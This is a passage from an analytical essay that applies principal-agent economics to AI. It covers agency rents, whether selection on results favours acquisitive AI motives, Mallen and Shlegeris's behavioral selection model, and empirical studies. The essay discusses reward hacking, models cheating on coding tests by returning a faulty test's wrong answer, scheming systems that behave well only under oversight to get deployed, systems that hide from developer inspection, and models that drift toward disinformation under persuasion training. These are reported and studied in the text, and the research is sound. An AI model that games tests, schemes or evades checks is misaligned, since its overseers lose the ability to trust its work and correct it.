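The worker does this because the written contract is only part of the agreement, and courts and custom supply implied terms. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, may lose the job and future ones, and will probably feel ashamed. Similar pressures provide much of a homeowner's protection against a bad contractor, though the multitask model leaves them in the background. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a contractor on a fixed wage divides his time as the owner wishes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield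 help explain why many real contractors behave roughly this way, and why a principal can't assume a machine will.

Writing the norms into the reward would not solve the problem, since norms depend on context. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients and time is short, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that developers build systems that can predict what a community would condemn and treat the predicted condemnation as a penalty.

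Predicting what an owner would object to now looks easier than it did in 2019, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can usually predict that an owner would object to a broken vase. Getting a model to give that objection enough weight is still hard. It may predict the objection accurately but give it little weight when the score depends only on boxes. Pell, similarly, knew what the homeowner would think about the gate code.

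Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest a way to tell aligned systems from misaligned ones. If a misaligned system loses more from human correction than an aligned one does, then a system's willingness to ask for human input is a signal of its aims. This works only while a misaligned system would lose more from being corrected than it expects to gain later by appearing cooperative. That condition failed when Pell was waiting for the larger job.

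### What agency rents are and why they might grow

Agency rent is part of what a principal loses by delegating. The contractor in the one-task model earns none, because the owner can lower the fixed sum until the contractor is barely willing to sign. Rents appear when something prevents this, such as the agent having no savings to put at risk.

Suppose a project is worth $200,000 if it succeeds. It succeeds 80 percent of the time if the agent works and 50 percent if she doesn't, and working costs her $6,000. She has no better alternative, and her pay can't fall below zero. She will work only if the bonus for success, b, in thousands of dollars, satisfies

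0.8b − 6 ≥ 0.5b

so b must be at least $20,000. On average she receives $16,000 for work that costs her $6,000, and her rent is $10,000. An agent with savings could pay $10,000 for the job up front, and the rent would disappear. Some AI vendors offer something similar. Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, promises business customers credits of up to $10 million if its engineering work is worth less than they paid, according to Dong.

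A more capable agent may earn more or less. If greater skill cuts the cost of working to $3,000, the necessary bonus falls to $10,000 and the rent to $5,000. If greater skill instead lets the project succeed 60 percent of the time without real work, idleness becomes harder to detect, so the bonus rises to $30,000 and the rent to $18,000.

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways in which society might gradually lose control to AI systems. In the first, AI makes people much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are hard to measure. People can use trial and error to find ways to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not to find out whether voting for her would bring about the society he wants. Companies keep raising profits, eventually by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces reduce complaints without reducing crime. In the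 second, AI systems that seek influence do well by whatever standard people apply, because this gains them more influence, until they no longer need to. An automated company might then take the money for itself.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this was a story about agency failure, which economists had studied at length. They had found many things that make it worse, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience and agents who can easily coordinate. They had not found that smarter agents make it worse, other things equal. They usually model agents as perfectly rational, and the rents in those models are still modest. Hanson thought rents would probably grow in proportion to the work done, so doubling the activity would about double both the gain and the loss.

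Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse, on average, with more capable ministers to choose from, and Hanson suspected the child would do better. He wrote that anyone who thought AI was radically different should bear the burden of arguing for it. He added that it was too early to work on the problem without knowing what powerful AI would look like. That objection is no longer convincing now that companies give AI agents long tasks to carry out on their own.

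### What the agency models leave out

Carlier and Davidson replied in 2020 that the literature is less informative about AI than Hanson supposed. They asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents. He thought it did not, since AI systems could earn quite ordinary rents and do the damage later, with the money and influence they had built up. Agency models do not cover that later damage. For example, if an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, economists do not count the shooting as agency rent.

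They first wrote that agents would inevitably earn some rents, but changed this to "could" after a reader pointed out that hidden action alone doesn't produce them. They thought the size of AI rents was an open question worth modeling. Rents would tend to be higher when monitoring is more difficult and tasks are more complex, while cheap copying of AI systems would increase competition and might lower them.

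The most basic of three assumptions that limited existing models is that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if she can't see which one it takes. Carlier and Davidson considered an older fear, that a capable system might do something disastrous its designers had never thought of. Stuart Russell's example is a machine told to reverse ocean acidification, which does so through a reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A model in which the principal already knows about that option excludes this danger by assumption.

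The second assumption is that the principal reasons at least as well as the agent. Carlier and Davidson searched at length and talked to contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well. In most models with the perfectly rational agents that Hanson mentioned, the principals are perfectly rational too.

The third assumption is that courts will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson gave this less weight, since people would presumably stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. One reader doubted that everyone would notice the problem in time.

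Hanson replied in the comments that he had claimed only that the burden of argument lay with those who said AI was different, not that the literature was strong evidence against Christiano. People often dismiss economic theory by listing its unrealistic assumptions, he wrote, but the same complaint would work against any theory in any field. He argued that human principals also overlook things their agents might do, and if this explained much of what goes wrong between principals and agents, economists would have had good reason to include it in their models. So either AI involves oversights of a very different kind or scale, or somebody should build models that include such oversights and show that they matter.

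Carlier and Davidson said the economists they had consulted expected little insight from such models, because the conclusions would follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson replied that this is also true of supply and demand, which is still useful.

Hanson was right that a list of unrealistic assumptions doesn't refute a theory, but the second assumption, that both sides are perfectly rational, concerns the point in dispute. Christiano worries that the gap in ability between people and AI systems will widen, and models with this assumption hold that gap at zero. The modest rents they predict are therefore not evidence about what happens as the gap grows.

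The example of young monarchs is a better argument, because the gap is real and many of their reigns went well enough. But their ministers were constrained by rivals, laws and a watchful court, which are the kind of outside support that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe. Some child monarchs still did badly. Edward V of England was twelve when he came to the throne in 1483, with his capable uncle Richard as protector, and within three months Richard was king. One case can't refute a claim about averages, but the average outcome is a poor guide when the worst outcome is losing the throne.

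Economists have since built some of the models that Hanson asked for. In work by Chen, Fudenberg, Bergemann and their colleagues on testing and limiting misaligned systems, the principal doesn't know the agent's aims but still knows what the system might do. Losses can be large when the stakes are large. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes with a worse outcome, in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If buyers can't perfectly tell ordinary machines from mutants that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. This result comes from competition among machines rather than from rents, so it doesn't refute Hanson's reading of the agency literature, but it does show that a catastrophe can occur in standard economic models when the assumptions allow one.

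### Which assumptions survive

Hadfield and Koh rejected the idea that economists could keep their existing models and simply relabel the humans in them as AI agents. They cited experiments in which language models choose much as the rational agents of economics textbooks do. But other research had questioned whether language models' preferences are stable, and little was known about how they form beliefs. Any finding also might not hold for the next generation of systems. Some of the evidence Hadfield and Koh cited, such as the weak scores of 2024 models on tests of economic reasoning, already doesn't hold for newer ones. They also warned that small differences between humans and AI agents can have large effects when many agents interact.

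Hadfield and Koh's last reason is that developers can't assume a system pursues the goal they trained it toward. They mention an AI model that researchers trained only to write insecure code, which then also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. The multitask model gives a principal no reason to expect this, because in it a distorted reward for one task changes how much the agent does of the others, but not what the agent wants.

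How well the assumptions hold depends on which relation they describe:

| Assumption | Customer and vendor | Developer and model |
|---|---|---|
| Work is costly to the agent | Holds, because computing costs money | Depends on training |
| The agent's preferences are fixed in advance | Roughly holds | Fails, because training shapes them |
| The principal knows the agent's options | Holds in part | Weakens as models become more capable |
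| The principal reasons as well as the agent | Usually holds | Already fails on some tasks |
| Someone can enforce the agreement | Holds, through courts | Holds while the developer can retrain the model or shut it down |
| The measure may differ from what the principal values | Holds | Holds |

The first row matters because most hidden-action models assume an agent who would rather not work. Hadfield and Koh point out that most humans dislike work but AI systems need not, since developers can in principle design rewards that leave no reason to shirk. The vendor then has the incentive to save effort, because it pays for the computing. A careless answer may come from a company that economized, a model that learned to stop early, or both, and only the company has any reason to respond to a better contract.

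Enforcement could change as AI agents begin to make deals themselves. Hadfield and Koh note that the legal system relies on registered identities, which AI agents lack, and discuss two remedies. Lawmakers could require every agent to have a registered person or company that answers for whatever it does. This fits badly with the usual rule that people are not liable for what they couldn't foresee or prevent, since an agent told to "make a million dollars" could do many things nobody foresaw. Alternatively, lawmakers could treat agents somewhat like corporations, able to sue and be sued, with their own assets that a court could seize. Some of the customer's money might then reach the AI agent itself, but paying it more or threatening to take its assets would change its behavior only if it cared about money.

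## The argument that selecting AI on results favours acquisitive goals

An AI system that cared about money or influence might come into use even if nobody set out to build one. Developers and customers keep choosing systems with good results, and a system that wants more than its task requires might be especially good at producing them. Christiano's influence-seeking systems gain ground in this way. The general argument has five premises:

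1. Developers and customers keep AI systems for their measured results.
2. The systems they choose among differ in motive.
3. An acquisitive goal raises those results at least as much as directed competence does.
4. The people choosing can't see which motive a system has.
5. A system keeps its motive after they have chosen it.

If all five hold, acquisitive systems make up at least as large a share of the systems in use as they did of the candidates. Selection increases their share only if acquisitive goals produce better results than directed competence does. If the results are equally good, their share stays the same.

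### Five rounds of selection

Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 systems, 100 of them acquisitive and 900 directed, and keeps only those that pass five independent trials. A directed system passes each trial with probability 0.5, so about 3 percent of the directed systems survive all five. The outcome depends on how often acquisitive systems pass:

| Chance that an acquisitive system passes each trial | Acquisitive survivors | Directed survivors | Acquisitive share of survivors |
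|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 28.1 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 28.1 | 3.5% |

The other four premises hold in every row. Only the pass rate differs, and it decides whether acquisitive systems become the majority or nearly vanish. After n trials,

odds after = odds before × (acquisitive pass rate / directed pass rate)ⁿ

This has the same form as the rule the homeowner used to judge her contractor from his results, except that the odds now describe the actual mix of systems rather than her belief about one man.

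Small differences in pass rates add up over many rounds. If acquisitive systems pass each trial at a rate of 0.51 and the others at 0.50, five trials raise the acquisitive share from 10 to 11 percent. But if the developer replaces the failures with copies of the survivors after each round, a hundred rounds raise the share from 10 to 45 percent. A disadvantage of the same size would cut it to about 1.5 percent over the same hundred rounds.

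The trials also have to be independent. If the last four repeat the first, a system that passes once passes every time, and even the large advantage in the first row raises the share of acquisitive systems to only 15 percent.

### What people select, and from what

Selection can favor a trait that nobody is looking for. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations, so only the travelers on that road keep going, and an observer might credit them with foresight. Alchian argued that markets select firms in much the same way, with profitable firms surviving whatever their owners wanted or understood.

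Alchian also warned that survival can result from luck. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins all day, and each pair played until the first winner lost his lead, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Luck like this weakens the argument about AI, because if chance decided most trials, acquisitive systems would pass about as often as directed ones and their share would stay near 10 percent.

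According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), training is the most obvious selection pressure on today's leading systems, but selection by developers and users who replace poor performers could matter more in future. Developers and users also care about price, speed and safety tests, however, and a developer may train the next model largely from scratch, losing much of what selection among finished models had achieved. These objections apply less to training itself, where software adjusts the same model after each of a huge number of scored attempts.

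Selection also depends on candidates having different motives. If none is acquisitive, no survivor will be, at least until something else changes its motive. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared models' preferences among outcomes with how much power each outcome would give an AI. Models had a moderate preference for non-coercive power, which did not vary with model size, but larger models strongly disfavoured coercive power. These preferences are limited evidence of what a model would do with a real opportunity, but they give little support to the idea that all models start out acquisitive.

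Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argued that language models have no such motives, which would make the starting share zero. Living things must maintain themselves to survive, so natural selection gave them drives to find resources and avoid danger. A language model produces outputs for other people and takes its goals from their prompts, so Heylighen concluded that it has no drive of its own to dominate or compete.

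But an agent can have a motive, in the sense used here, without anything like hunger, and training might instill one. Heylighen also thinks that models absorb human values from human writing, but that writing also contains a good deal of ambition.

### Whether wanting more improves results

Pell had an extra reason to finish the house early, because a good result would get him into a larger one. An AI system that wants influence has a similar reason to pass its tests. Ambition can make a real difference in people, because it gets them to work longer hours, but it may matter much less in AI. If training has taught a directed system to do its best on every task, an acquisitive system won't try any harder. It could even do worse if it spent part of the trial looking for passwords.

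A common reply is that power helps with almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separated this into several claims. Even if power would help an agent reach its goal, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, still less that it will do so to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad, for example, could use more money but would not rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because other things matter too.

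The selection argument can partly withstand this objection because it requires only some agents to seek power, not most. Selection could then increase their number. But Thorstad's point about degree still applies. If a purchasing system does better by bargaining harder, selection favors hard bargaining. It gives no further advantage to a system that also has the goal of running the company, unless that goal improves its purchases.

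Economists faced a similar problem when they asked whether markets favor firms that maximize profit. Radner and Dutta (1997), in *Profit Maximization and The Market Selection Hypothesis*, showed that an entrepreneur who maximizes expected discounted dividends is certain to fail eventually, while many other behaviors give a firm some chance of lasting forever. If new firms behave in sufficiently diverse ways, practically all the firms left after a long time will not have maximized profit. A firm that pays out its earnings has less in reserve for a bad year. Similarly, an AI system that takes every available gain may fail a trial that a more restrained one would pass.

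Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, found that when firms have market power, one that gives up some of its own profit can outlast its profit-maximizing rivals if doing so hurts them more than it hurts the firm itself. Some methods of training AI score each attempt at a task against other attempts at the same task. The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen pointed out in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) that such training would reinforce an attempt that sabotaged the others.

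### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives a more general account of which motives training favors. It treats an AI's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that influence what it does in particular situations. A motive is a pattern that favors whatever actions the AI expects to lead to a particular outcome, which can be as large as gaining long-term power or as small as writing a closing bracket in a line of code.

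A motive gains influence when the behavior it causes leads training, or some other process, to select it. If a model's wish to please a grader produces answers that score well, training strengthens the computations behind that wish. Selection can therefore favor some motives over others within a single model, even if the developer never chooses between separate systems.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram to predict which motives training will favour. In their example, a coding agent's actions determine how many tests its program passes and how highly a reward model scores it. These add up to the reward. The reward determines which motives training strengthens, and those motives then influence the system that people use.

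Suppose the agent wants the log file that records its rewards to show a high number. If it can edit the file, it will, but this doesn't change the reward used in training, so training doesn't strengthen the motive. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, and training then strengthens the motive just as it would strengthen a desire for the reward itself. How much training strengthens a motive can thus depend on what the agent is able to do.

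In this simplified setting, three families of motives fit the selection process equally well:

- **Fitness-seeking:** The AI wants selection itself or a close cause of it. A reward-seeker wants a high reward. An influence-seeker wants to shape what the AI does once people use it, and will give up some reward for that if necessary.
- **Scheming:** The AI has a long-term goal and needs selection as a means. For example, it might want as many paperclips as possible in the distant future, and behave well in training so that people will deploy it.
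- **Mixtures of narrow drives:** The AI might want to pass tests when it is coding and to please the reward model when it is chatting. In the right proportions, such drives produce the highest-scoring behavior although none of them aims at selection.

All three can produce the same behavior in training but lead to different behavior later. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a schemer to seek long-term power in deployment, because power serves almost any long-term goal. A system with a mixture of narrow drives might behave much as it did in training, although some mixtures would be dangerous.

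Schemers and influence-seekers both have acquisitive goals. But in the model, neither has an advantage over a mixture of narrow drives that scores just as well. Selection therefore doesn't change the share of acquisitive motives among those that score best, just as it didn't when both kinds of system passed half their trials.

An agent with the motive the developer intended, however, can score lower than agents from the three families. Suppose 5 of the coding agent's 100 tests contain errors. An agent that wants to write a correct program passes only the other 95, while an agent from any of the three families passes all 100. If the developer keeps every system that scores above 90, both kinds of agent remain, just as Alchian's market keeps every profitable firm and not only the most profitable. But if training keeps pushing toward the highest score, it gradually favors the other motives over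 the intended one.

The claim that acquisitive goals improve results is more plausible when the measure is distorted, but even then such goals improve results no more than a narrow drive to pass tests does. The developer can remove the advantage by correcting the five tests. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that the developer could instead tell the agent during training to do whatever the tests reward, so that an agent that simply follows instructions can also earn full marks.

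### Counting the possible goals

When several motives score equally well, something other than the score must determine which one a model learns. Mallen and Shlegeris call such influences implicit priors. The most familiar comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate human writing before anyone rewards it for results. During training, many current models probably never try certain tricks that would have earned more reward, so training never reinforces them. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect even dangerously capable systems to behave in the highest-scoring way, because developers won't have optimized them that far.

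A single broad goal may also be easier for a network to represent than many separate drives, and it guides the AI in situations it has not met before. But narrow drives are quicker to act on, since the AI doesn't have to work out how passing a test serves its plans. They may also be all that training requires if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

The most disputed influence is the number of goals that would lead to scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argued that a very wide range of long-term goals would lead a model to seek high reward as a means to achieving them, whereas models that don't scheme need fairly specific goals to earn the same reward. Carlsmith admitted that the argument was not especially principled, but thought it was reason to take the possibility of scheming seriously until someone explained why training would avoid it.

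In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) answered with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. They described a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those examples gets most of the other problems wrong. From counting these functions, one would expect the network to fail on new problems, but it could solve them.

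Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing favors one over another. The probabilities then depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the only two are that an event happens or doesn't, for instance, any event has a 50 percent chance. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming would arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

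Carlsmith replied with an analogy in which Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, we should give a good deal of weight to his having eaten Chinese food. If we then hear that he played golf last week, although the city has far more movie theaters than golf courses, we learn little about what he ate. We would learn much more from hearing that he loves Mexican food.

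Similarly, the network's success at addition is evidence against scheming only if whatever makes networks generalize well also makes them less likely to learn schemers' goals. Belrose and Pope suggested some reasons to think it does. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behavior drastically when it notices a subtle sign that nobody is watching. Carlsmith had not seen this case made in full, but agreed that good evidence of this kind would quickly outweigh any counting argument.

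Belrose and Pope also questioned whether an AI has a goal apart from its behavior. They cited the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about frogs. If the black dots in a frog's world are nearly always flies, natural selection can't favor frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Belrose and Pope thought this hardly matters, because selection only has to produce the right behavior in situations the frog is likely to meet. This is reasonable as long as the situations stay the same, but they change when a developer moves a system from small tests to a job with much more access. The developer may then find that the system was pursuing something that coincided with the intended goal only in the tests.

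The parallel argument shows that the number of possible goals is a poor guide to their probability, but it doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.1 percent either. The starting share matters. If acquisitive systems pass each trial with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.5, a starting share of 0.1 percent grows to only 1 percent after five trials, while a starting share of 10 percent grows to 54 percent. After ten trials, the 0.1 percent share would reach 10 percent.

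### What developers can see

So far, this section has covered selection by people who can see only an AI's results. Economists who study how preferences evolve have found that selection can work out differently when others can see someone's preferences. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) modeled people who meet in pairs and whose material payoffs determine how well their preferences spread. A stable outcome must be efficient if people can observe each other's preferences, and must be a Nash equilibrium if they can't. In a Nash equilibrium, neither person can do better by changing only their own behavior, even if both would gain by changing together.

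*Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) surveyed this literature and found that evolution favors pure material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. People who can recognize a selfish partner can adjust how they treat him. Similarly, a developer who could recognize an acquisitive system could decline to release it.

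Developers do test for bad motives, and these tests can counteract training that favors them. One idea is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless in an isolated setting. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. In the example with 1,000 systems, a final inspection that caught nine in ten acquisitive systems would bring their share back down from 54 percent to about 10 percent.

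But an influence-seeker would refuse the offer because it wants to stay in use, and a schemer probably would too. Mallen therefore argued that developers who keep removing the motives they can detect may be left with motives that are harder to detect. A reward-seeker might also learn from such training to distrust the offer. If training keeps producing systems that fail inspection, a company has to release a system it knows is flawed, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind its competitors. Mallen worried that competition would push companies toward the riskier choices.

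Ordinary alignment tests have a similar weakness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a reward-seeking model may score highly on them because it aims at the grader's approval. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded in *Training Natural Schemers* that a reward that does not favor scheming may still fail to prevent it when a model that behaves well only under oversight looks the same in training as an aligned one.

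Mallen and Shlegeris expect unintended motives to be less likely if developers can select directly on a model's internal computations. But they say the methods for doing this may still be too unreliable to withstand much optimization.

### Whether the motive lasts

An acquisitive motive that helped an AI get selected could fade afterward. A schemer has to remember that it wants high reward only to serve its long-term goal, and that it should stop seeking reward once something else serves that goal better. If training never requires this extra reasoning, the reasoning may disappear, leaving an AI that just wants reward. Mallen gave this as one reason to expect fitness-seekers instead of schemers.

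In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained agents toward a sequence of goals with particular shapes and colors. Preferences from early training persisted after the agents had moved on to new goals. When two goals shared a feature, such as a color, reversing the order of training could significantly change what the agents ended up valuing. A developer who tries to train away an unwanted motive may therefore get a result that depends on what the model learned first.

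If motives do change after selection, they can also change for the worse. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen noted that many fitness-seekers would be easy to satisfy, since a system that wants a high score on its current task doesn't need control of a company. But if copies of an AI share a memory, one copy might take up a more ambitious goal, by chance or because somebody gave it a very ambitious task, and pass the goal on to the rest. Developers who had examined the AI's motives on the first day would then be wrong about them.

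An AI might also change its aims by thinking about them, which the behavioral selection model leaves out. After a reader raised this, Mallen called it the model's most important omission and wrote that reflection might be the main cause of AI motives. He still thought the model useful for predicting systems in the short and medium term. It would be less useful if training shaped motives step by step, with each step depending heavily on the one before, or if AI systems eventually did most of the work of designing their successors' motives.

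### Jobs that reward acquisition

How much an acquisitive goal improves results depends largely on the job. Suppose a coding agent has an hour to repair a program inside a sealed environment, and success means passing a sound set of tests. Money, contacts and passwords would not help it. An agent that wants them can at best match one that only wants to repair the program, and it loses time if it looks for them.

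In a loosely bounded version of the same job, by contrast, an agent that can reach the files containing the tests can use that extra access to score well. If it can obtain more computing power than the task allows, it can try more solutions. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a drive to gather resources can contribute to reward in coding environments, but doesn't earn the highest reward on its own, because the agent also has to do something useful with them.

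Customers, cash, information about rivals and bargaining power all tend to raise profit, so a system that runs a business for profit and likes having these things will often do what the owner rewards. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) suggests that people may explicitly train models to acquire resources where this helps with more valuable work. Acquisition of this kind is part of the job and can be competence under the owner's direction, since a system that keeps to the owner's instructions can seek customers just as hard as one that wants them for itself.

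The difference in profit comes from gains that the owner would forbid. Suppose that directed systems' quarterly earnings vary with luck, following a normal distribution with a mean of $10,000 and a standard deviation of $4,000. An owner who tries many systems and keeps those that earn more than $10,000 drops half of the directed ones each quarter. An acquisitive system makes about $3,400 more by keeping suppliers' mistaken refunds and selling customers' details, so it beats the target 80 percent of the time. These are the pass rates that raised the acquisitive systems' share from 10 percent to 54 percent after five trials.

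The owner can offset this advantage by checking how the systems earn their money. If each quarter she catches and drops three in eight of the acquisitive systems, their pass rate falls to 50 percent and the advantage disappears. If she catches half, the rate falls to 40 percent, and after five quarters only 3.5 percent of the remaining systems are acquisitive.

This assumes that she has a fresh chance of catching every system each quarter, but some systems may be better than others at hiding what they do. If she always catches one half of the acquisitive systems and never the other, 37 percent of the systems left after five quarters are acquisitive, and she can't catch any of them.

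## What AI systems have done when judged on results

An owner who catches a system selling customers' details still has to work out why. The system may have learned only that such sales raise profit, with no further goal, in which case the fault lies in the measure alone. It might instead have a drive to score well, and so look for whatever the grader rewards. Or it might have an acquisitive goal and use a good score to get money, access or influence. Mallen and Shlegeris include versions of the last two in their families of motives.

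On the day she catches it, all three explanations may fit equally well. They differ in what should happen when circumstances change:

| Explanation | What should change the behavior | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted measure, no further motive | Tasks unlike those that taught the behavior | A new belief about what the grader rewards |
| Drive to score well | A new belief about what the grader rewards | Learning that the user wants something else |
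| Acquisitive goal | A chance to gain something of lasting use | The end of scoring |

Real systems may mix the three, and most experiments make only one of these changes.

### Cheating on coding tests

The evaluation group METR reported in 2025 that leading models were already cheating on coding and research tasks. Measured rates depend heavily on what the tester counts as cheating. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) describes how the security company Endor Labs tested the Anthropic model of that name on 200 real tasks that involved repairing vulnerable software. The model's code worked in 59.8 percent of cases but fixed the vulnerability in only 19 percent. *Endor Labs Tested Fable 5 on Real Security Work* reports that the company counted 38 of the 200 cases as cheating, nearly all because the model reproduced a published fix from its training data. A model can do that without any wish to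 cheat, so this rate is poor evidence about motive.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used problems where cheating was easier to identify. Each had a visible test with the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent could still pass by making its program return the test's wrong answer.

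OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 7 percent of cases when it worked alone. Its behavior changed sharply when Vaid gave it information about what the system accepted or what teammates had done. These figures come from several of the 17 experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty team record | 6% |
| Only a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
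| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Other models also copied accepted cheats. When the record included one, the cheating rate rose from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

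Vaid also placed single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors and no work was labeled "accepted." On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds.

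A drive to score well could explain the large effect of the statement about acceptance, since agents learned from it what would earn a pass. But they may also have read it as permission. Many cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning, and telling GPT-4.1 that the test was known to be faulty cut its copying from 86 to 44 percent. An agent that wanted only to pass would have had no reason to stop copying, because copying still earned a pass.

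Neither account easily explains why a third of agents copied a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. Vaid suggests that the agents also got a method from the record. They had found that correct code failed, and the record contained code that passed. An agent could copy that code without any goal beyond finishing the problem.

The habit of cheating also didn't last long. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. The rate was 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Agents had nothing to gain in these experiments except acceptance, so we can't tell from them whether any agent had an acquisitive goal.

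### Testing for a drive to score

To separate a drive to score from a mere habit, a researcher can change what a model believes about its grader and leave the task alone. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this by training two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

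grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the leadership prefers it

Suppose the first copy uses the style 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent. The 50-point gap means the model follows the grader rather than the leadership. The gap would be negative if the model followed the leadership, and near zero if it kept its old habits. The contrast matters because a model that had only learned that graders like the style might adopt it assuming that users like it too.

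Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while the model's preferences among users, leadership and a fictional law changed comparatively little. In one evaluation, a late version was asked for a random odd number and given a stray piece of data showing that a grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4.

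The same dependence appeared in tests of honesty. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in an early one.

The researchers checked their method on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. That model's gap on one coding style averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second cheating model, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned the cheating behavior less fully.

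This is good evidence of a drive to score well, at least in versions that users never receive, but it doesn't show the reason for that drive. Højmark and colleagues say that a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other aim, and that their definition covers both.

### Winning customers, voters and followers

Companies also want models that win over an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of each version.

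The table gives the results of the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus the 50 percent that a tie would give:

| Task | Model | Gain, in points | Measured harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
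| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The largest increase El and Zou report in their summary is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, which is correct but starts from a low base. For sales, they pair a 6.3 percent gain with a 14.0 percent rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised deception by 5.7 percent. For elections, they pair one model's gain in votes (Llama) with another's rise in disinformation (Qwen).

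Harm rose on nine of ten measures across the two models, even though both were instructed to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. A post about a bombing changed the reported death toll from 78 to 80. Human readers also chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains were not limited to the simulated audience.

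A distorted measure is enough to explain all this. Training made a model more likely to write whatever had won, so if a winning pitch contained a false claim, training reinforced the claim along with the rest of the pitch. The setup gave the model no money or influence to keep.

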